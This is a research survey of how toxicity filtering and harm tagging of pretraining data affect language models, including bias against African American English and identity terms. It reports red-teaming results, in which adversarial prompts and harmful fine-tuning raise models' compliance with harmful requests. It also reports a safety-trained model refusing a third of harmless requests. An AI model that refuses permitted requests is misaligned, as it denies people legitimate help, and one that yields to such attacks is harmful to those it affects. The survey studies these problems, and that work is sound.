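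Stricter filtering produced models that generated less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. On every dataset, the model that identified toxicity best was trained with an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of the text with the lowest toxicity scores. Welbl and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. When they trained a toxicity classifier on their models' internal activity, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 for the unfiltered model to 0.73 for the most strictly filtered one.

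Filtering also affected tasks unrelated to toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, average question-answering performance fell by 0.7% at a threshold of 0.9, which kept 95% of the text, and by 2.7% at 0.3, which kept 61%. Having less data may explain some of this drop, but performance improved by 1.7% with the inverse filter, which also removed data. Text with high toxicity scores also tended to score higher for quality, so the filter was probably removing useful writing.

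These differences remained after fine-tuning, so later training doesn't automatically make up for what a filter removed. The weaker recognition of toxicity could also affect future corpora, because developers now use language models to label training text for harm.

Thresholds from the two studies aren't comparable. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the text in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, but only 0.6% of the documents in Welbl and colleagues' version of C4 score that high. The blocklist probably explains part of the difference, since C4's developers had already applied it to that version. The studies may also have scored long pages differently.

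### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that including some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify later. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% and trained two models at each level.

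One hypothesis is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in the same internal directions as unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity would damage those concepts too. In a tiny test model, patterns that were rare in training did overlap more with others. In larger models, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity were slightly better at detecting toxic text when the training data included 4chan.

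The researchers then reduced toxicity with several methods. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies, one preferable to the other. The table shows average Perspective scores, multiplied by 100, for continuations of prompts from two datasets, along with the loss on ordinary web text.

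| Training data | Later method | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
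| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| With 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any detoxification after pretraining, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected. With weak steering or DPO, the model trained on 4chan became less toxic than the one trained only on C4, at almost the same loss. The advantage isn't consistent, though. Strong steering of the C4 model and medium steering of the 4chan model raise loss by about the same amount, and in that comparison the 4chan model is much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. With ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, the 4chan text helped very little, giving a ToxiGen score of 37.6 instead of 39.3.

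Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan text and less well with more. Li and colleagues call their result a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data. That claim is too strong for an experiment with one small model size, one source of toxic text and Perspective as the measure of toxicity.

The experiment also doesn't test misjudged text, because the researchers chose 4chan for being toxic. Its posts would add mentions of some minorities to the training data, but many would be hostile. The experiment does weaken the case for very strict filters, because it suggests that developers can keep some toxic text and deal with its effects later.

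### Detoxifying the model later

One of Welbl and colleagues' comparisons also favours methods applied after training. They had the model trained on unfiltered text generate up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose one with a low toxicity score. When they collected 25 outputs this way for each prompt, at least one was toxic for 31% of toxic prompts and 5% of non-toxic prompts. The figures for the model trained on the most strictly filtered text were 41% and 17%. Choosing among continuations requires more computation for each answer, but it doesn't remove anything from the corpus.

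But later methods have biases too. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Only one acts through training data, by further training the finished model on comments that people had rated non-toxic. The other three act during generation. PPLM adjusts the model's internal activity, GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a second model, and output filtering generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic.

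Xu and colleagues compared dialects using pairs of tweets with the same meaning in AAE and white-aligned English, which is fairer than comparing unrelated tweets. They kept the pairs that Perspective rated non-toxic, and also collected non-toxic tweets that mention minorities. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

Continued training, PPLM and GeDi all increased perplexity more on AAE and on tweets about minorities than on white-aligned tweets. Output filtering wasn't part of this test because it doesn't change the model's predictions. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets about minorities, equivalent to increases in loss of 0.74 and 1.46. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English, and the strongest version of GeDi raised that ratio to almost 400.

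Crowd workers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original. Detoxification reduced quality more after AAE prompts than after white-aligned ones, and the detoxified models were especially likely to go off topic.

PPLM and GeDi leave the training data unchanged, so their figures aren't evidence about filtering a corpus. Even the fourth method only adds training at the end and removes nothing from pretraining. Some of the increase in perplexity also comes from detoxifying the models with news comments and testing them on tweets. Wang and colleagues cite both this paper and the one by Welbl and colleagues as showing that detoxifying training data marginalises minority groups, but only the DeepMind experiment tests that directly.

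### Evidence from newer models

Both 2021 studies used models that are tiny by current standards. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between groups on a newer model trained on filtered data. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured whose names the filters remove and left the effect on trained models to future work. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* argues that filters erase marginalised groups from what models learn, but it didn't involve training a model either. Li and colleagues did train models and tested them with toxic ToxiGen prompts, which target 13 groups, but they reported only overall averages.

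The gaps may be smaller in current models. Dolma's toxicity filters removed only a small part of its web content, whereas the strictest DeepMind filter removed 78% of the documents. Current corpora are also many times larger than C4, so more text about each group is likely to remain even if its share of the corpus is the same.

Developers now often combine harm filters with quality filters that remove much more text. Most of the quality filters that Deas and colleagues tested scored documents classified as African American English (AAE) lower than documents in white-aligned English. A model trained on text that passed such filters could therefore be worse at AAE, even if its developers never ran a harm scorer.

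## What tagging misjudged text teaches the model

Tagging avoids some of the damage that filtering does, because the model still trains on the text that the scorer flags. But the model also trains on the tags, including the wrong ones. If a scorer often flags harmless text in a dialect, filtering reduces how much of that dialect the model trains on. Tagging keeps all of that text, but the model learns that the dialect often comes after the "bad" symbol.

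### The conditional training objective

In Korbak and colleagues' version of conditional training, a program splits each document into sentences x¹, x², …, xⁿ, and the scorer gives each sentence a reward R. For toxicity, R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, so it lies between −1 and 0. A sentence gets the "good" control token if R is at least t, a threshold that the developer sets, and the "bad" token otherwise. The program puts each sentence's token c in front of it, and the model trains to maximise the log probability of the combined sequence:

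log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a sequence. The log probability is a sum with two parts for each sentence:

log π(cⁱ | everything earlier) + log π(xⁱ | cⁱ, everything earlier)

One part of the training objective teaches the model to predict, from the document so far, whether the scorer will flag the next sentence. The other part teaches it to write the kind of sentence that follows each tag. The model therefore learns to imitate the scorer as well as the text, and the objective treats correct and wrong tags the same way.

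When the toxicity models generated text after a "good" token, Korbak and colleagues blocked both tokens from the output. They also left a random 1% of training sentences without a token, because this slightly improved the model's ability and hardly affected its toxicity.

### What Korbak and colleagues found

The models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens from 1.95 million documents in The Pile. Detoxify scored every sentence.

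Each finished model wrote 4,096 short passages without a prompt, and Detoxify scored those too. The average toxicity was 0.0141 for the model with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for the one with conditional training, a reduction of 92%. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the first model wrote about 14 toxic passages per 1,000 and the second wrote about one. Toxicity was still falling when training ended.

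The method did little harm to the model's abilities. The conditional model was slightly better than the ordinary one at guessing the last word of a passage. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 71.4 after fine-tuning, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model and 71.0 for one trained on filtered text. However, the text it generated had a less varied vocabulary than the ordinary model's.

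Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke offensive text, over ten rounds. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. The prompts kept getting more effective against both models up to the last round, so neither was safe from this kind of attack.

Detoxify assigned the tags and also produced all these toxicity figures, so a model that had learned Detoxify's mistakes would get credit for them. The paper reports no human ratings and no results by group. Korbak and colleagues cite work on social bias by Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues as a reason to avoid filtering, but they didn't test whether tagging avoids the same bias.

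### A threshold near zero

The paper lists the toxicity threshold t as 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, but the intended value is almost certainly −5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The reward is never above 0, so no sentence could reach a positive threshold and every sentence would get the "bad" token. With the negative threshold, a sentence counts as "good" only if Detoxify gives it a toxicity of 0.00056 (about one chance in 1,800) or less.

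This threshold is far stricter than any ordinary moderation threshold. Passages from the ordinary model scored 25 times the threshold on average. Even the conditional model's passages averaged about twice the threshold, though a few high scores could account for that.

Korbak and colleagues don't state what share of sentences got the "bad" token, but it could be large. A similar threshold tested for Dolma, 0.0004, removed about 30% of the content. This is only weak evidence, because two classifiers can give very different scores to the same harmless sentence.

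A threshold this low makes small biases matter. If an identity term doubles the odds of toxicity, a mild bias, any neutral sentence that would have scored between 0.00028 and 0.00056 without the term now gets the "bad" token. With the factor of 13.5 from the earlier example, so does any neutral sentence that would have scored above about 0.00004. At a threshold of 0.5, neither factor would change the tags on these sentences.

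The team chose the threshold based on the toxicity of the model's output and how closely its predictions matched GPT-3's. Neither measure would reveal that the tags were wrong about a particular group.

### What the model imitates when asked for "good" text

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of sentences that follow the "good" token:

P(sentence | good) = P(sentence) × P(good | sentence) / P(good)

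The threshold makes P(good | sentence) equal to 1 for every sentence that passes and 0 for the rest. Conditioning on "good" therefore removes the flagged sentences and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. A developer would get the same distribution by deleting individual sentences with the same scorer and threshold. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) similarly describes the method as training a model to imitate internet text conditioned on alignment scores.

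The match is only approximate in practice. A model never fits its training data perfectly. Tagging also leaves flagged sentences in place as context for the ones that follow, whereas a filter would have deleted them. Korbak and colleagues supplied a "good" token only at the start of each passage, so later sentences depended on it less directly.

Suppose a corpus has one million sentences, 0.1% of them in a certain dialect. The scorer flags 40% of the dialect sentences and 10% of all sentences.

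| | All sentences | After "good" | After "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Dialect's share | 0.1% | 0.067% | 0.4% |

A filter would also reduce the dialect to 0.067% of the text. But the tagged model also learns from the "bad" sentences, where the dialect is six times as common as in the "good" ones. Learning this difference improves the model's predictions, so training encourages it. The model then associates "good" text with mainstream English, just as it associates it with the absence of insults.

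The sixfold difference is an odds ratio:

(0.4 / 0.6) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 6

This difference doesn't depend on how common the dialect is, and it is an error only to the extent that the flags are wrong. If all 400 flagged dialect sentences were abusive, the model would be right to learn some of it.

A person who writes to the model in the dialect would see a smaller effect, because the model also takes the prompt into account. Suppose that someone who has just written a sentence in the dialect writes the next one in it 95% of the time and otherwise switches to mainstream English. If the developer supplies a "good" token before each sentence, the probability of staying in the dialect becomes

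(0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 92.7%

That change is small for one sentence, but it accumulates, so the chance of staying in the dialect for ten more sentences falls from 60% to 47%. Under these assumptions, the model would still usually answer in the dialect, but it would drift out of it more often than a human writer does.

### Harm tags in Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) developed a larger system that marks flagged text with a token meaning "potentially unsafe content" and has no "good" token. The program inserts the warning token at random positions, so that it makes up about 5% of the sequence. The model learns to predict this token like any other, and a high predicted probability serves as a warning.

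The developers use the warning in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. The model keeps several candidate continuations as it writes. At each step, it computes how likely the harm token is to come next in each candidate, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

The researchers combined the tags with rewritten versions of harmful pages, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and texts that explain why certain behaviour is wrong. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. The table shows the results after two further rounds of training, one that included safety examples and one on harmless mathematics problems.

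| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest score | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts added | 20.0% |
| With harm tags and Safe Beam Search added | 8.4% |

The method in the last row changes both the training text and how the model generates its answers, so these results don't show how much each change contributed. Like Korbak and colleagues' results, they are overall averages, not broken down by group.

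Safe Beam Search could make a scorer's bias worse, because it always discards half of the candidates, however harmless they are. In the dialect example, flagged text makes up 40% of the dialect and 10% of the corpus, so the model should give the harm token a probability of about 2% in the dialect and 0.5% overall. Although both probabilities are low, the search will tend to discard candidates in the dialect first if the candidates differ mainly in dialect. A rule that discarded only candidates above a fixed probability, such as 3%, would keep them. This prediction is based on how the procedure works, and nobody seems to have tested it.

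### Whether the errors follow a pattern

These mechanisms suggest that a model can learn a scorer's errors as its standard for acceptable text. This can happen only if the errors follow a pattern, the model learns the tags closely, people use the model in a way that relies on the tags, and later training leaves the association in place.

Random errors would do much less damage, because they would make the "bad" token a weaker sign of harm without associating it with any particular group. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data and found that filtering can still work with noisy labels if the model gets enough pretraining. More training wouldn't help with systematic errors, because the model can't distinguish them from the rule it is supposed to learn.

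The evidence that scorers make systematic errors is strong in general but less direct for the version of Detoxify that produced these tags. That version was trained on Jigsaw's "unintended bias" dataset, so it is reasonable to expect it to penalise identity terms less than older classifiers do. But the classifiers that Reichert and colleagues trained on the same dataset still had an identity bias, and the dataset wasn't designed to address dialect. No published test seems to have measured either bias at a threshold as low as 0.00056.

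The Safety Pretraining scorer is easier to assess. It combines a language model that follows a written rubric with a small trained classifier, and uses whichever score is higher. Maini and colleagues chose the higher score to catch as much unsafe text as possible, and accepted that this would also flag more safe text. If each part wrongly flags 5% of safe documents, together they wrongly flag between 5% and 10%.

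The rubric scores text from 0 to 5. Text can score 1 for slang and 2 for a brief mention of religious or political beliefs. A developer who tagged all text scoring 1 or higher would therefore be marking slang as harmful on purpose, not because the classifier made a mistake.

The trained classifier may also have an identity bias. To give it more examples of harm, Maini and colleagues added 3,000 toxic statements from ToxiGen and 3,000 toxic comments from Jigsaw's collection. They left out the harmless statements that ToxiGen includes to balance the toxic ones. The 30,000 ordinary web pages in the training data will include some harmless mentions of the groups that the toxic statements target, but probably too few to restore the balance.

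*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audits the scorer that Maini and colleagues released. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 975 documents that the scorer had given a 5, the most harmful score. Claude gave only 2.7% of them a 5, and gave 61% a 0 or 1. Typical examples of documents wrongly scored 5 were safety data sheets, source code, records of who owns a website, and pages stuffed with search keywords. Claude also gave lower scores to 98% of the documents scored 4 and 85% of those scored 3.

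These errors clearly vary by type of document, not by social group, though the audit didn't compare groups. A model trained on such tags might learn that safety data sheets are unsafe, which would be odd but probably not unjust. The audit also relied on another AI system's judgement, and it looked only at documents with scores of 3 or more, so it doesn't show how much harmful text the scorer missed.

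### How closely the model learns the tags

The 92% drop in Detoxify scores shows that the model learned much of what Detoxify responds to. If it had learned nothing from the tags, starting with the "good" token would not have lowered the scores.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took models trained with the Safety Pretraining methods and trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to separate safe web pages from unsafe ones. These classifiers separated the pages most cleanly in models that had seen harm tags from the start of pretraining. Without tags, starting the other safety measures early made only a slight difference.

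The labels for this test came from the same scoring rubric as the tags, so a model that learned the rubric's quirks would also do better on the test. The result is good evidence that tags shape how a model represents text, but it doesn't show that the model has a better grasp of harm.

Neither study shows that a model has learned a scorer's bias against a group. A model could learn the main pattern, that insults are "bad", and miss a weaker association with a rare dialect. In the example, only 400 of 100,000 "bad" sentences are in the dialect, so learning this association improves the model's predictions very little. Larger models trained on more text probably learn rare patterns better, which would make the problem worse as models grow. A simple experiment could test for the bias directly by measuring how much better a model predicts harmless sentences in a dialect after "bad" than after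 "good". No published study seems to include this experiment.

### What the model gains by seeing flagged text

The main advantage of tagging over filtering is that the model can still learn from the flagged text. In the example, a filter would delete 400 of the 1,000 dialect sentences, whereas tagging keeps them all, so a model trained on the tagged text should be better at understanding people who write in the dialect.

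Some evidence supports this reply. The conditional model kept almost all of the ordinary model's ability. Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest text made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and Sam and colleagues also found that models trained this way were the least safe. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) warns that simply filtering out unsafe content can impoverish a model, and cites control tokens as an early success.

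But the reply doesn't remove the worry, because a model can understand a dialect well and still treat it as a sign of bad writing when asked for "good" text. None of these studies reports results for separate dialects or groups, so they also don't show how well a tagged model understands the dialects that its scorer penalises.

### Whether the model relies on the tags in use

The association does most of its harm when the developer uses the tags. If the model generates text without a "good" token, its output should return to the original mix. In the example, 90% of the text has a dialect share of 0.067% and 10% has a share of 0.4%, which averages to the original 0.1%. But then the tags don't reduce toxicity either, so a developer who wants that benefit has to accept the associations that come with it.

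In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, that condition held by design, because every test of the conditional model began with the "good" token. It is less clear whether it held for commercial models such as Google's PaLM 2, which had tags on only part of its pretraining text. Korbak and colleagues mention that the tagging gave good results for toxicity, but that result covers text as a whole and doesn't show how the tags affected particular groups. There is a real risk that they affected some groups differently, because they came from Perspective, which is more likely to give high scores to tweets in African American English (AAE) than to white-aligned ones.

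Tagging only part of the corpus wouldn't remove the bias under the "good" token. If a random 10% of the sentences in the example had tags, 60 dialect sentences would follow "good" and 40 would follow "bad", so the sixfold difference would remain, though the model would have fewer examples to learn it from. The model would also train on 900 untagged dialect sentences, which should help it write in the dialect when nobody supplies a tag.

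Developers of recent models may not use tags. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering followed by safety training. For the safety training, the developers trained a separate model to follow their safety principles, then trained the final model to imitate both that model and a more capable one. In such a system, a harm scorer's errors affect the pretraining text only by changing what the filter removes.

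### Whether later training undoes the association

Most people use models that have had extensive training after pretraining. If that training corrects a false association between a dialect and harm, tagging errors matter much less.

Some results suggest that what a model learns from tags is hard to remove. Maini and colleagues compared a model trained with tags from the start of pretraining with one that saw tags only during later instruction training. After both were trained further on mathematics problems, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the first model and 30% against the second. But the first model had also seen tagged examples during instruction training, which refreshed the association between tags and harmful text. Mathematics problems also contain nothing that contradicts this association. The experiment therefore tests whether the association fades during unrelated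 training, not whether it would survive a developer's deliberate attempt to correct a known bias.

Korbak and colleagues also found that tags worked better when used from the start of pretraining than when added after 50% or 90% of it. This suggests that habits from ordinary pretraining are hard to replace, and the same might be true of habits learned from tags. The team also tried ordinary training after conditional training, but measured only average toxicity.

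*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserted comments into pretraining documents, written from the point of view of an assistant with stated values. Each comment could cite articles of a written constitution. For each of five articles, the paper then tested removing every example that cited it from the later training data. The finished model still cited the removed article, at 21% of the usual rate on average, while a model trained without the comments never did. Values from pretraining can therefore persist in the finished model even if the later training data never mentions them.

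Other results from the same study, however, suggest that later training can change a model's behavior a lot. Training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When 3,000 safety examples were added to the chemistry data, the rate was again about 2%.

The most relevant result concerns over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. The released Safety Pretraining model refused 33.2% of harmless requests in the study's tests. When the researchers took its base model and applied their own later training, the figure fell to 17.3%, about the same as for models that had never seen harm tags. The original later training therefore probably caused most of the excess refusals, and the tags did not make them permanent. The new training also made the model easier to attack. (Maini and colleagues' own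 test of 300 harmless requests had found no cost in over-refusal, which shows how much such figures depend on the test.)

Rathi and Radford found that developers could still train a model to behave well on medical questions after filtering medical text out of its pretraining data, so a gap in pretraining doesn't rule out good behaviour on that subject later.

None of these experiments trains a model on tags that are wrong about a group and then tries to correct the model. The outcome would probably depend on what the later training contains. Examples of good answers in AAE could help the model separate dialect from harm. But if the developer chooses those answers with a reward model, the reward model may have its own dialect bias, which could strengthen or weaken the association between AAE and harm.

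Of the four conditions, the best supported is that harm scorers make patterned errors, which many studies have found. There is good general evidence that models learn from tags, but no study has directly tested this for a group whose text is misjudged. Each developer chooses whether to use tags. The least certain condition is that a false association persists through later training, because the available experiments measure the persistence of other things.

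### When tags help most

Sam and colleagues also show that the effect of tags depends on how the developer uses them. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing the Safety Pretraining measures at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Models that started the measures later trained only on safe text until then.

With ordinary text generation, models were usually safest when tagging started after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With Safe Beam Search, both base models and those trained further were safest when tagging started at the beginning. The researchers suggest that the search depends on a reliable link between the harm token and unsafe text, and that more exposure strengthens this link. If so, tagging from the beginning would make the tags most useful for the search, but it would also teach the model the scorer's mistakes most thoroughly.

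With Safe Beam Search, earlier tags led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests, but a larger share of the answers the model did give were helpful. Sam and colleagues think early tags may help the search pick out unsafe text more precisely. Their test used ordinary requests, so it would not reveal a problem that affected only one dialect or group.

### Comments and semantic signals instead of one tag

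A single "good" or "bad" token combines everything the scorer responds to. A user who wants text without insults also gets less of anything else the scorer rates as harmful, such as a dialect, and cannot ask for one change without the other. Two methods from 2026 avoid this.

The first is the method in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where the scorer only chooses which documents receive a comment. A language model then reads the document up to the point where the comment will go and writes the comment. The researchers also added comments to a random selection of harmless documents with the same total length as the flagged ones. If the scorer wrongly flags a safety data sheet, the model may simply write that nothing is wrong with it. Every flagged document therefore gets a second reading, but the model that writes the comments can also make errors, and the final model learns from those.

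In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the two tokens with 844 signals. They used a sparse autoencoder to break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics or styles, and grouped 7,208 of these features into the 844 signals. During pretraining, some signals mark features present in the next piece of text, others mark features that are absent, and the rest are left out.

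This could let a developer ask for text without insults and leave the dialect unspecified. It also solves a practical problem that Castillo and colleagues point out: a developer who chooses a few tags in advance has to pretrain the model again to control anything else. But some of the original features respond to several unrelated things, and another AI system, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged which were good enough to keep. A signal for "offensive language" that also responded to AAE would bring back the original problem.

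The design makes such an error harder to override. Castillo and colleagues compare an ordinary model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, which has to guess from the text so far which source it is imitating:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, source) × P(source | text)

The sum is over the two sources. A few informal sentences in the prompt raise the probability that the source is Reddit and change the style of the answer. If the developer specifies the source instead, the prompt can't change it. In their 3-billion-parameter model, the text can't alter the developer's signals, which were more robust to adversarial prompts than the methods they were compared with.

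That robustness is useful against someone trying to make a model write abuse. But if one of the signals wrongly treats a dialect as offensive, a person's sentences in that dialect would also do less to change the model's style. The model also had very little AAE to learn from under any combination of signals, because its training text came from FineWeb-Edu, where Deas and colleagues found almost none.

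## Testing a scorer and reducing its errors

A developer who wants to keep a scorer's mistakes from affecting a model should look for them before pretraining, because nobody has shown that later training undoes their effects. Rescoring a corpus also takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

### Matched pairs

Many tests for bias compare matched pairs, two texts that differ only in an identity term or only in dialect. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned such comparisons into a single measure. They swap the identity term in a text x for other terms on a list and average the change in the score f:

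gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over the swapped versions x′

One toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. On short, harmless comments from a real forum, the average gap was 0.14.

Two sentences that differ only in an identity term should sometimes get different scores. For example, "That's so gay" is often an insult, but "That's so straight" seldom is. Garg and colleagues therefore focus on comments that raters had labeled non-toxic, where swapping the term is less likely to change the correct score.

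*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known set of matched sentences. It covers seven groups of people and has 18 tests of hateful text and 11 of harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

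Perspective correctly passed 84% of the neutral sentences that name a group, but only 54% of the positive ones. It passed 16% of the sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, and 4% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja, another commercial product, passed every neutral and positive sentence but caught only 8% of the explicit expressions of hatred, a failure that a test using only harmless sentences would have missed.

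Testing a scorer on different sentences for each group can create false gaps between the groups' error rates. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four language models on HateCheck. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When they compared only templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

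Dialect pairs are harder to make because a program can swap a word, but changing a dialect requires a good translator. The pairs in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) come from an earlier project in which crowd workers rewrote 2,019 African American English (AAE) tweets in mainstream English. Human rewriting avoids the odd spellings that complicated the tests of reward models. But the tweets were chosen because a dialect detector rated them 99.9% likely to be AAE, so they may contain more dialect features than most AAE writing.

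### Labelling flagged and unflagged text

Matched pairs can show that a term or dialect changes the score, but people have to label a sample of the corpus to estimate how many real documents the scorer misjudges.

Suppose a scorer flags 1 million of a corpus's 100 million documents. People label 400 randomly chosen flagged documents and find that 60% are harmful. The 95% margin of error on this precision is

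1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.048

or about 5 percentage points. The same labels also give a good estimate of the false-positive rate. About 400,000 of the flagged documents are harmless, and nearly all of the corpus is harmless, so the rate is about 0.4%, with a margin of 0.05 points.

Recall is much harder to estimate. If 0.1% of the 99 million unflagged documents are harmful, the scorer has missed 99,000 harmful documents and its recall is 86%. But a random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents will contain only about one of these, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample contains none, one or several.

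| Harmful documents in the sample | Chance | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 99,000 | 86% |
| 2 | 18% | 198,000 | 75% |
| 3 | 6% | 297,000 | 67% |

*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes the same problem with rare false positives. When a sample is expected to contain about one error, the estimate is zero more than a third of the time and at least double the true value about a quarter of the time.

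The solution is to sample more heavily where errors are likely, then correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each document by 1/p, where p was its probability of being sampled. Suppose 90% of the missed harmful documents are among the 1% of unflagged documents with the highest scores, and the developer labels 500 documents from that 1% and 500 from the rest. The first 500 should contain about 45 harmful documents, each representing 1,980 documents in the corpus. Labelling 1,000 documents this way, instead of choosing them uniformly at random, reduces the standard error of the estimated number missed from about 99,000 to about 46,000.

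Most of the remaining error comes from the low-scoring documents. The second sample of 500 will usually contain no harmful text, but that result is consistent with a harmful rate of up to 0.6%. At that rate, the scorer would miss almost 600,000 harmful documents and its recall would be below 50%. This is a real possibility because politely worded hostility often gets a very low score. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing some of the documents with a second scorer that responds to different features.

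*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a daily version of this method, in which the risk score is used only to choose what reviewers see, never as a label. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), dividing texts into ten groups and drawing 60 from each reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Welbl and colleagues also oversampled high-scoring passages for their human raters and reweighted the results. The ideal sampling weights depend on the figure the developer is trying to estimate (*Low-Shot Validation*, 2021), so any choice of weights is approximate.

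To detect bias, the developer needs a separate sample for each group. With 400 labels per group, the measured difference in precision between two groups has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. Reducing that maximum to 5 points takes about 770 labels per group. A random sample of flagged documents will contain almost none in a rare dialect, so the developer has to search for them. Dialect detectors often choose the wrong documents, so speakers of the dialect should check whether each text is in the dialect and whether it is harmful.

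### Testing the trained model

After pretraining, developers often measure progress by scoring the model's output. If they use the same scorer that filtered or tagged the corpus, they can't see the errors it makes on both the corpus and the output. The table shows an invented example of 1,000 outputs from each of two models.

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Open insults, which the scorer flags | 10 | 1 |
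| Polite hostility, which it misses | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless dialect, which it flags | 10 | 3 |
| Toxic according to the scorer | 20 | 4 |
| Harmful according to people | 20 | 11 |

The scorer's ratings show an 80% reduction in toxicity, while human ratings would show a 45% reduction. Under the scorer's ratings, the loss of seven harmless dialect outputs also counts as an improvement.

Using a different scorer to judge a filter's results helps only if the two make different errors. Welbl and colleagues used their own classifier to filter a model's outputs during generation so that they could evaluate the results with Perspective. But they trained that classifier on comments released by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so it may share some of Perspective's mistakes. They filtered the training data with Perspective because it best matched their evaluation measure. They learned only from human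 ratings that most of the high scores remaining after filtering were false positives.

Developers can also measure loss gaps. A large gap for one group's text is good evidence of a problem, but Welbl and colleagues prove that a small gap doesn't rule one out. Their proof concerns filtering at generation time. A model writes a document x with probability p(x), and a filter accepts it with probability c(x), which is never lower than some minimum ε. If the filter rejects the document, the model tries again. The probability of the final output is

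p′(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, p′(x) is at least ε × p(x). Averaged over the document's n tokens, the loss can therefore rise by at most

−ln(ε) / n

If the filter accepts only 1% of documents about female actors and each document has 100 tokens, the loss on those documents rises by at most 4.6/100 = 0.046 per token, even though the system has almost stopped writing about female actors. If it accepted one in 100 million and each document had 1,000 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.018 per token. The increase is small because the filter lowers each document's probability only once, and the per-token loss averages that change over all the document's tokens.

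Filtering the training data affects the model's output less exactly, because a model never learns the filtered distribution perfectly. Welbl and colleagues still advise the same caution, since a model that did learn it perfectly would have the same small loss gaps and the same bias. A developer should therefore also sample open-ended text from the model and count how often each group and dialect appears.

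### Balanced training examples

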